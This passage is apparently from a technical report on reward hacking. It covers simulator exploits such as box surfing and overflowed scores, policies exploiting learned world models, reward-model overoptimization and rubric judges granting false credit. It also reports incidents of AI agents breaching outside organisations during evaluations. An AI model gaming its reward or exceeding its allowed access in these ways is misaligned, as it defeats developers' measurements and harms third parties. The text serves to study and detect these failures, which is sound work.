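A static check could flag the step size. If the model file listed the springs and masses, the check could also find the fastest oscillation, calculate its growth over an episode and warn the developers. They could then halve the step, but this doubles the computing time and only reduces the first second's growth from 2.7 times to 1.65. A better repair is to update the position using the new speed rather than the old one, which keeps the energy within fixed limits as long as ωh is below 2 and takes no extra computing time. Some settings files call both methods "Euler", though, so the check would have to identify which one the engine uses.

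The check could not flag the twitching itself. A policy that pushes a limb back towards its resting point, with more force the further the limb strays, acts like a spring. The spring's stiffness depends on the policy's weights, which do not exist before training.

### Soft robots, aircraft brakes and hooked legs

In some simulators the agent can change the size of the time step. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator set the time step automatically, using shorter steps for robots with more cells because these were assumed to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the physics engine pushed them out with an upward force. The added energy made the robots vibrate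 and drift quickly across the floor. Someone inspecting the configuration for the step size would have found a rule instead of a number, and the result of that rule depended on the robots' bodies.

In another case from the collection, Robert Feldt evolved control software in 1997 for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the stored value overflowed and the simulator sometimes read it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress, so these solutions received a perfect score.

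These systems used artificial evolution, which copies and varies the designs that score best. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy differently, but it also depends on the simulator's score. The cases are weak evidence of how often such exploits happen, because Lehman and colleagues selected them from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits".

The catalogue by Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples of specification gaming in 2020, with the same bias towards memorable cases. The walking robot with hooked legs comes from a 2019 video by Code Bullet. Krakovna and colleagues don't give the robot's reward or the physics engine's settings, so a reader cannot tell which approximation let the robot slide.

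### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

The best-documented case is a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams of agents in MuJoCo. The hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward. Agents that strayed too far from the play area received a penalty. The area contained walls, boxes and ramps, and agents could grab the loose objects and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so.

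The teams learned by self-play, each training against the other's current policy, so each new strategy on one side gave the other a new problem to solve. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.

The researchers had thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which became known as box surfing. They could do this because the move action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground, and a box the agent was gripping moved with it. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

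Reading the reward would not have revealed box surfing. Someone reading the environment's code could have noticed that an agent does not need to touch the ground to move, but would still have had to imagine an agent standing on a box it was holding. An evaluator who watched the trained agents after 300 million episodes would probably have missed box surfing too.

Self-play makes such surprises harder to anticipate because the configuration can stay the same while the task changes. The seekers had no use for box surfing until the hiders learned to lock the ramps, and nothing in the configuration specified when that would happen. OpenAI wrote in its post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

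Box surfing arguably met the seekers' objective, since they found the hiders. It would be a problem if someone wanted to use the learned behaviour on real robots, which cannot drag a box across a room while standing on it.

Sheridan lists box surfing and leg hooking among the failures that *goodhart* cannot catch. One of the tool's advisory warnings covers physics exploits. It can remind developers to test the simulator, but it does not identify a faulty rule, and its absence is very little evidence that the simulator is free of exploits.

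### When the simulator is a neural network

Some developers replace the physics engine with a learned simulator, or world model, which is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its rules are in its weights, so nobody can find a missing condition by reading the code. *RENEW (2026)* describes the main danger, model exploitation, in which a policy finds events that the network predicts wrongly and uses them to earn returns it could not get in the true environment.

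Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner for tasks that included picking up a cube with a robot arm. The planner improves a sequence of actions by running it through a learned model and scoring the predicted result. In the cube task, the model predicted that the cube had attached to the gripper after a grasp that had missed, so closing the gripper beside the cube could score as high as holding it. Retraining the model on what happened when the arm carried out its plans recovered part of the lost performance.

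*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found a larger gap in a published model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained policies inside learned simulators and then ran them in a conventional physics model. In one comparison, the policies almost never fell in the learned simulator but fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model. The available recording of the robot walking contains no falls, and the part of the network that predicts falls was trained only on recorded states, not on the network's own predictions. During training, a policy could therefore enter states that the fall predictor had not been trained on.

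More accurate simulators did not reliably produce policies that walked better. Singh retrained 18 copies of the published simulator on new data, and all predicted motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Thirteen of the 18 still produced policies that failed, so a developer who chose between simulators by their short-term accuracy would often have chosen badly.

The configuration was little help. It gave 500 training iterations, while the paper about the simulator gave 2,500 and the released network was labeled 5,000. Singh read the source code line by line and compared its calculations with those of a rebuilt version to find out how the fall predictor had been trained.

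Singh, an independent researcher, used one robot model, one gait and no hardware. Some of the falls may reflect differences between the hand-built physics model and the one that generated the original data, rather than policies exploiting errors. But walking was possible in the hand-built model, since the published policy scored 0.942 out of 1 there and some policies trained in the released simulator also walked.

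Finance offers a less convincing example. Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, trained trading agents on a network that imitated an artificial options market. The market allowed no riskless profits, but the network's errors created some, which Zhang calls "ghost arbitrage". Agents penalised for breaking the market's rules made zero or negative average profit per step, compared with 0.0191 for a strategy that never traded. The penalties therefore failed to produce good traders, but agents losing money is weak evidence that they successfully exploited the network's errors. The main support for that exploitation is a theorem and the finding that improvements in profit tended to come with more rule-breaking.

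### How accurate a learned simulator has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* extends the theory of reward hacking to simulators. A pair of simulators is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the first simulator but worse in the second. When an agent can make any small adjustment to its policy, almost every pair of different simulators is exploitable, just as almost every pair of different rewards is hackable.

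Skalse and colleagues proved a guarantee for rewards when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies. That guarantee has no equivalent for simulators, so the restriction helps less there. Their proof also fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, as they always do if there are only two policies, and the newer paper adds the missing condition.

Small errors may be acceptable, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before the two simulators can disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

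H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the largest difference between the two simulators' predicted probabilities for the outcome of any single action. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

If ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A learned simulator with an error of 1 per cent is then safe for 11 steps, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.91. The error can be at most about 0.01 per cent for a discount factor of 0.99, and about one part in a million for 0.999, the value in the MiniHack configuration.

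A reviewer can read γ in the configuration but has to measure δ against the real environment. The worst error over all states and actions is hard to measure, especially because a capable agent may reach states where nobody has collected data. The bound also describes the worst case and applies only to finite sets of states and actions. If a robot's position can take any value, the formula could count a prediction that is off by a thousandth of a millimetre as completely wrong, which would make it far too strict.

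### Permissions in a file and access in practice

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the false assumptions behind simulator exploits also arise outside simulators. Their example is a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes.

Agents that write code or use a computer work in environments made entirely of software. The configuration often lists an agent's permissions, for example that it may write to one folder and has no internet access. But other programs have to enforce these permissions, and if one of them ignores a setting or contains a bug, the agent can do more than the configuration allows. The agent may also have access to a service with wider permissions than its own.

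Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an early, simple exploit. Researchers were evolving programs whose output was supposed to match text stored in target files. One program deleted the files. The scoring code didn't handle missing files properly, so it then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. The rule for comparing output with the target files was reasonable, but the programs could also alter those files.

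Much more capable agents have since reached real systems. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security evaluations that it called misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

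A configuration check might catch a misconfigured evaluation by comparing each permission with an approved list, or by flagging a network connection in an evaluation that should be isolated. This works only if the mistake appears in the files and the check has the correct setting to compare against. A file with the correct setting, such as "no internet access", looks the same whether or not anything enforces it. To find out, developers have to run harmless tests from inside the environment and confirm that each forbidden action fails. These tests are easy to repeat after every change, but they cover only the routes somebody thought to try.

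### Energy checks and exact replays

Checking energy conservation is often the easiest way to detect physics exploits. A simulated robot's total energy should rise by no more than the work its motors do, so with the motors off it should stay level or fall. The oscillator would fail this test within a few steps. Developers need access to the masses, speeds and motor forces, and they have to allow some tolerance because every simulator makes small errors.

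The same test would probably not flag box surfing, because the force that moves the agent would count as a motor. A momentum check could flag it, since the agent and the box speed up together with nothing outside pushing them. But the check would also flag ordinary walking, because agents in this game move on the ground through a force that no other object exerts.

Zhou and colleagues built a more practical detector, SimuGuard, for simulated robot benchmarks. It flags an object that has just touched something, moves faster than half a metre per second, and changes speed suddenly within one step. It then discards cases that gravity or a push from the robot could explain. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step, although the robot was not touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

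To find the cause, the researchers replayed the episode with the same robot actions but made the engine separate the objects more slowly. This time the can stayed in the basket and the attempt passed. They traced the fault to a fixed threshold in the collision code of PhysX 5.3.1, which made the engine report an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching. With a smaller threshold, like the one in version 5.4.0, the control model LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89.

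A static check could now flag the old version number, but before anyone had found the fault, that number would have looked harmless.

This fault mostly hurt the robots' performance. On the five tasks where it was common, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an event. A faulty simulator can therefore make a good policy look bad. Nineteen episodes that contained one still succeeded, sometimes because the can flew out and landed back in the basket. The policies Zhou and colleagues tested had not learned to exploit the fault, but an agent trained to make objects move fast could have a reason to do so.

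The monitoring added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing per step in the simulator with the can. Over a training run of ten million steps, that adds between 21 and 32 hours if the steps run one after another. Replays are also slow because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects touch, so each replay has to start from the beginning. Developers could reduce the added time by monitoring only a sample of episodes.

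### A second engine and suspicious scores

Another test is to run the trained policy in a different physics engine, where an exploit of the first engine's errors may stop working. Zhou and colleagues compared two engines by placing the can in the basket at 300 positions, without a robot. The can flew out in 91 per cent of cases in PhysX with the benchmark's settings, and in 5 per cent in MuJoCo with its default settings. Shortening the time over which MuJoCo removes an overlap raised its figure to 42 per cent. A disagreement between engines is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show which engine is right, and two engines can share the same mistake.

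Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, points out that measurements used to match one simulator to a real robot may not carry over to another simulator, so engineers may have to repeat much of the work for each one. *PolySim (2025)* trains a policy in several simulators so that it depends less on the assumptions of any single one, and reports that the resulting controller worked on a real humanoid robot without further training. Developers who do this should keep one simulator out of training and use it for testing, because the policy may have adapted to the errors of all the others.

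Tests of a learned simulator have to include running a policy in it as well as checking its predictions. Singh ran an existing, working policy inside each simulator and found that the results ranked the simulators well by the quality of the policies later trained in them, although this was only a secondary test. Training a new policy in each simulator, which is the fuller test, took between 1.8 and 2.7 hours on a 2017 laptop, so even a small team can do it for a robot like this one. The fuller test needs an independent physics model, which Singh had to build by hand.

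Reviewing unusually high returns takes almost no extra work, because the training program already records them. Feldt came to suspect the aircraft simulator this way. Lehman and colleagues also describe an agent for the Atari game Q*bert that raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by using a bug unknown to the game's original developers. Developers can estimate in advance the highest return that the robot's motors and the length of the episode would physically allow, then inspect any episode that exceeds it.

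An exploit that adds only a little to the return stays below such a limit. Box surfing would also be hard to find this way, because the hide-and-seek rewards were fixed at +1 and −1, and one team's gain was the other's loss. OpenAI says that tracking reward is not enough to measure progress in such games. Somebody also has to watch recordings. A person who watched a thousand recordings, spread over the 380 million episodes before box surfing appeared, would see one episode in 380,000.

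## Reward components that are themselves learned

A learned reward component is a part of the reward, and a trained model computes that part. One example is the network that scores how gently the warehouse robot handles parcels. It takes up two lines in the configuration, a file name such as "gentle_v3" and a weight of 0.5.

### A file name and a weight

The configuration gives the weight, 0.5, but not the range of the scores it multiplies. If the network's scores run from −1 to 1, the component adds or subtracts at most half a point per step. If they run from −20 to 20, one very gentle step can earn 10 points, as much as a delivery. After the usual penalty of 1 point, a robot could then collect 9 points per step by holding a parcel gently and never delivering it. To check whether the reward favors idling, the developers would need to know the range of scores and the score a motionless robot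 gets, and they can find out both only by running the network.

A reward with several learned components is even harder to review. Suppose one model scores a chatbot's answers for accuracy, with a weight of 1, and another predicts whether users will approve. A candid answer scores 1 point higher for accuracy, and a flattering one scores 3 points higher for approval. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer's total reward is 0.4 points higher. If the weight is 0.4, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 points higher. A reviewer comparing the two configurations would see only a small change in one weight, because the model files would be the same.

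A configuration check can still confirm that the reward network is the version the developers tested by comparing the two files' checksums (short codes derived from a file's contents). This would catch a retrained network saved under the old name, which is an easy mistake to make, but it can't show whether the network's scores are any good.

### From comparisons to a score

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual way to train a reward model for language. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The network gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores predicts the rater's choice:

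probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, even for someone who knows exactly how the developers trained the network.

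The developers then optimise a policy against the scores. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually to maximise

average score − λ × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy gives only a kind of answer that the old one gave once in 1,000 attempts, and is otherwise the same, KL is the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. λ sets the penalty for moving away and often does appear in the configuration.

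### Why a low average error gives little protection

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Good results show that it works on answers like the ones the raters saw. Optimisation then changes which answers the policy gives, favouring any that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the true quality of an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but gives a score of 2 to the other one, which is worthless. Its average error is only 0.002. But best-of-n sampling selects a worthless answer whenever one appears among the n candidates. That happens 6 per cent of the time with 64 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 5,000.

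There is a limit on the damage. Each candidate is an ordinary sample, and the winner is one of the n candidates, so

average error after best-of-n ≤ n × average error before

With four candidates, the average error in this example cannot exceed 0.008. With 1,000, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because quality ranges from 0 to 1. A low test error is therefore reassuring if the optimisation is light.

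Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates and can make the worthless answer almost certain. If that answer scores 2 and an average answer scores 0.5, switching entirely to the worthless one gains 1.5 points and incurs a penalty of 6.9λ, so it beats the starting policy whenever λ is below about 0.22. A reviewer can read λ in the file, but not the worthless answer's score or its frequency of one in 1,000.

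A bigger test set is only a limited help. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 from the starting policy before the true objective began to fall. That is enough for a policy to give only answers of a kind that the starting policy gave about once in 22,000 tries. A test on 10,000 random answers from the starting policy would have about a 63 per cent chance of including none of them.

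These calculations describe the worst case, in which errors fall on rare, highly scored answers. Real errors may not follow that pattern, so experiments are needed to measure how much true reward a policy loses in practice.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

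Let d be the square root of KL. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

R is 0 for the starting policy. Roughly, α determines how fast the true reward improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, KL is also known exactly from the number of candidates:

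KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these results:

| d | Number of candidates, n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The peak is at α/(2β), or 2.5. Hardly anyone will generate 24 million answers to one question, so the compute required limits how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy in practice. Reinforcement learning can move much further.

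For the second formula, the true reward peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a d of about 2.7. Developers who believed β was 0.3 would keep training until d was about 10.3. By then the true reward would be −1.7, lower than before training, while the proxy score would probably still be rising.

Nobody can read α and β from the proxy's weights. Gao and colleagues fitted them afterwards to gold scores measured during optimization. The curves have some predictive power. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a team that had measured several small models could estimate the peak for a larger one.

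The number of comparisons in the training data was a less reliable guide. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. More data helped above that point, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* confirms that the 2022 work identified no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. A configuration might list the sizes of the model and its dataset, but a reviewer could use these numbers only with curves from a very similar project, and somebody would have had to pay for the true scores used to produce those curves.

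Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, so the configuration names only a dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the true reward rises and falls in these projects too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these projects well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward.

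Policy size and the penalty λ mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, whereas larger networks found new exploits in the traffic experiments. However, only two policy sizes were compared. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on other settings.

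They also calculated what might happen if developers collected fresh comparisons and retrained the reward model k times along the way. If α and β stayed the same each time, this would add βd log k to the true reward. With β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 points. The researchers did not test this, and the formula must fail at some point because it predicts that gains grow without limit as rounds are added.

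The gold model is also a simplification. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and an experiment that treats the labels as the truth cannot measure that error.

### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

Reward models are underspecified in the same way as the image classifiers that did equally well on ordinary photographs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They then turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

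On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models predicted the preferred summary 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. These results would give a developer no reason to choose one model over another. But when two models trained from different starting copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The same was true for a chatbot's answers, and at all three model sizes.

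As reinforcement learning trained a policy against one reward model, the 25 models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its summaries, especially when λ was low. The policy had adapted to the particular model scoring it. The configurations for two such runs could differ only in the reward model's file name.

Averaging several reward models helps. In best-of-n sampling with the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time, as scored by a bigger reward model. Averaging five models from different starting copies raised this to 90 per cent, but averaging five from the same starting copy raised it only to 87.3 per cent. The five reward models listed in a configuration may therefore be less varied than they appear.

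Averaging reward models cannot remove an error they all share. When a chatbot was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward, but under another, which scored factual accuracy, they became short and dropped most of their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

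The bigger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. When the researchers evaluated the answers with a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Developers who test a policy with a second reward model should therefore check where its training data came from.

### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

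A rubric looks easier to inspect than a reward model because it is written in plain language. For a medical question, it might award points for naming the likely cause, mentioning a drug interaction and advising the patient to see a doctor. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others, with all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers but never supplied the training reward.

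Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. They calculated the share that all three panel models rejected, giving more weight to criteria worth more points.

| Subject | Judge in training | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9 per cent | 39 per cent, rising to 65 |
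| Medicine | Strong | 92.1 per cent | 15 to 21 per cent |
| Science | Weak | 75.8 per cent | 63 per cent, rising to 75 |
| Science | Strong | 92.1 per cent | 19 to 28 per cent |

By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new medical credits were wrong by the panel's standard, even though the cheap judge had started with a seemingly adequate agreement rate of 83 per cent. The figures before training cover all criteria and the later ones cover only new credits, so they are not directly comparable, but new credits are the better guide to what the policy is learning.

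A separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors showed the same problem. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with things they never stated, or accepted answers that matched the general topic but not the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

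Even correct grading did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

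A static check could have given some warning here. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9 per cent depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Anyone could make this count before training and suspect that long answers might do well, but they could not tell from it how far quality would fall. The researchers describe the link between the imbalance and the decline as a correlation.

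The experiment used only one seed per configuration, and its panel also consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the judges. The gap between the weak and strong judges is large enough that it probably does not depend on the seed, but the smaller differences within each run deserve less confidence.

### How a judge's accuracy depends on what surrounds it

Developers can reduce the role of a learned judge by giving it fewer decisions to make. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Its grader is designed for training as well as testing, so its mistakes could become part of a reward.

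One study compared two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs. A language model judging the runs by itself had a precision of 0.53, so almost half of the runs it passed were failures. Its recall of 0.83 and overall agreement of 0.72 imply that it passed about a third of all failed runs. An agent trained against such a judge would often be rewarded for failing.

The second grader takes each action that changes something and compares it with a list of correct actions. Ordinary code checks exact details, such as an identification number, and the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges only flexible matters, such as whether a message has the right content. Froger and colleagues also added checks against hacking. This grader had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95.

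A configuration could describe both graders as a "language model judge". Running them on labelled examples revealed the difference between them. Even the score of 0.99 was measured on a fixed set of runs, and an agent that trains against the grader may produce kinds of failure that the set does not contain.

### Learned graders compared with running the program

Programming tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because running a program shows what it does. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used tiny programs made from six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A program's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. A learned grader, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, predicted this score from how often each operation and each pair of operations appeared.

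With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08 whichever grader the researchers used. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised that average to 0.83. Choosing by the learned grader raised the true score up to about 512 candidates, but by 2,048 it had fallen to 0.10, even though the learned grader's own scores kept rising.

In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling. Heavy optimisation therefore does not always lower the true score, at least at the levels the researchers were able to test.

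They also asked whether a simple statistic could predict the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned score and the true score on ordinary candidates. If both scores follow a joint bell curve, then

expected gain with the learned grader = ρ × expected gain with a perfect grader

The rule failed in both directions, so developers cannot rely on measuring ρ once before training. In the larger program task, a grader with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect grader's result with 4,096 candidates. Real language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 with 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the best answers even though their scores were poor overall. A version of the rule based on rankings did much better, with a median error of about 4 per cent for the real judges, but it too needs a sample of answers with known true scores.

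In a test with actual reinforcement learning, the true score fell by 90 per cent while the score from a fixed reward model rose. When the reward model was updated during training with a 10 per cent stream of execution results, the true score was six times as high as with the fixed model. Reddy M and Karmakar call their work partly a position paper and say they deliberately kept most of the experiments small. They also treat execution as the truth, which is reasonable for their toy programs but less so for software whose tests cover only some of the required behaviour.

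### Looking inside a reward model

Someone could object that a reward model is easier to inspect than a policy, because it exists before the agent's training starts and its weights stay fixed unless somebody updates them. Developers could study it in advance with interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a network. One such method is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as answer length, from the network's internal signals.

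The objection is right for very simple models. The learned grader for the tiny programs has about 43 numbers: one for each of the six operations, one for each of the 36 ordered pairs, and one for the program's length. As a good static check, a reviewer could see which operations earn points and work out a high-scoring program that does nothing useful.

A large network has no comparable list. To use a probe, developers have to load the network, feed it examples, record its internal signals, and train the probe on those signals. This is a dynamic check because it involves running part of the grader, and its result depends on the examples they choose. The file name and weight in the configuration only help them locate the network.

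The most useful examples would be the answers a policy gives after training against this reward model, but those do not exist yet. Developers can guess at some of them. For instance, a developer who thinks of lists can easily reformat a hundred answers as lists and see whether the scores rise. But the preference data in the chatbot experiment gave little reason to think of lists, because they were equally rare among good and bad answers.

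A successful probe can show that the network contains information about length, but the score may not depend on that information. Changing the length and measuring the score tests this directly.

### Evaluator stress tests

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this kind of experiment into a routine test. For each answer, their program makes several versions with a different format but the same content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. It makes other versions that keep the format but paraphrase the content or cut it down to key information. The judge scores them all, and the program calculates

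G = (drop from changing the format) / (drop from changing the format + drop from changing the content)

If an answer scores 8, its reformatted versions average 6 and its reworded versions average 7.5, then G is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Most of the answer's advantage came from its format, so the program flags it. The researchers set the threshold using examples that people had labelled. For simulated robots and games, they instead change details such as the physics settings, expecting a reward earned through a simulator bug to disappear.

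On 1,200 labelled answers from language models, the reported precision was 74.2 per cent and the recall was 78.6 per cent. About 17 per cent of the answers exploited the judge, so these rates imply roughly 161 exploits found, 44 missed and 56 false alarms. On 2,156 labelled reinforcement learning episodes, the reported precision was 78.4 per cent and the recall was 81.7 per cent.

The full system had an F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, of 0.734, compared with 0.651 for a method based on probes and 0.534 for a check of length alone. This is weak evidence against probes, since a different probe might have done better.

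The headline figures warrant caution. The overall result for language models equals the best of the eight results for combinations of task and judge, and the other seven are all lower, so it cannot be the average of all eight. The formula for G can also give values outside the researchers' stated range of 0 to 1 when rewording an answer raises its score. In one of their examples, the format term is 0.31 and the content term is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6.

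*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning, on the same number of labelled episodes, but attributed them to a set of six detectors. At least two of those detectors compare the training reward with the true reward, and developers who had the true reward would hardly need a stress test. Until another team repeats the work, the figures do not show how well the stress test would perform without the true reward.

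The idea behind the test is still sound enough to use, and the researchers estimate that it adds only 2 to 4 per cent to the computation. They report that their system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. It can only do so once a policy is in training and producing answers to rewrite. It also checks only for weaknesses that somebody designed the rewriting program to test, so a judge that overrates confident false claims could pass every test of bullet points and headings.

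## Missing reward terms and tests that accept wrong work

A short, readable reward can still mislead a reviewer. The formula can leave out something that matters, or a clear rule such as "1 point if all the tests pass" can rely on tests that accept wrong answers.

### A term that nobody wrote

Sheridan lists missing reward terms among the failures that *goodhart* cannot detect and gives "tokamak coil balance" as the example. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion research machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. If the user lists no source for coil balance, *goodhart* has nothing to compare and can only give a general reminder that a constraint may be missing.

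Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies in a simulator and ran them on a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policies received a separate measurement of the difference in current between the ohmic coils, which help drive the plasma current, so the designers evidently thought it worth tracking. But the paper describes no failure caused by leaving that difference out of the reward, so the example is only a plausible illustration.

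The same paper has a clearer example of a reward term that only someone who knew the hardware would include, since nothing in the desired shape or position of the plasma suggests it. When the current in a coil changes direction and the policy commands too little voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period. Degrave and colleagues added a term that marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to raise the voltage at those moments. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes another term of this kind. HL-3's power module allows each coil's current to cross zero only once, so the reward includes a penalty of −1 for any coil whose current crosses again.

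The effect of a missing term can be large. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, combine the scores for separate goals with a weighted average:

reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

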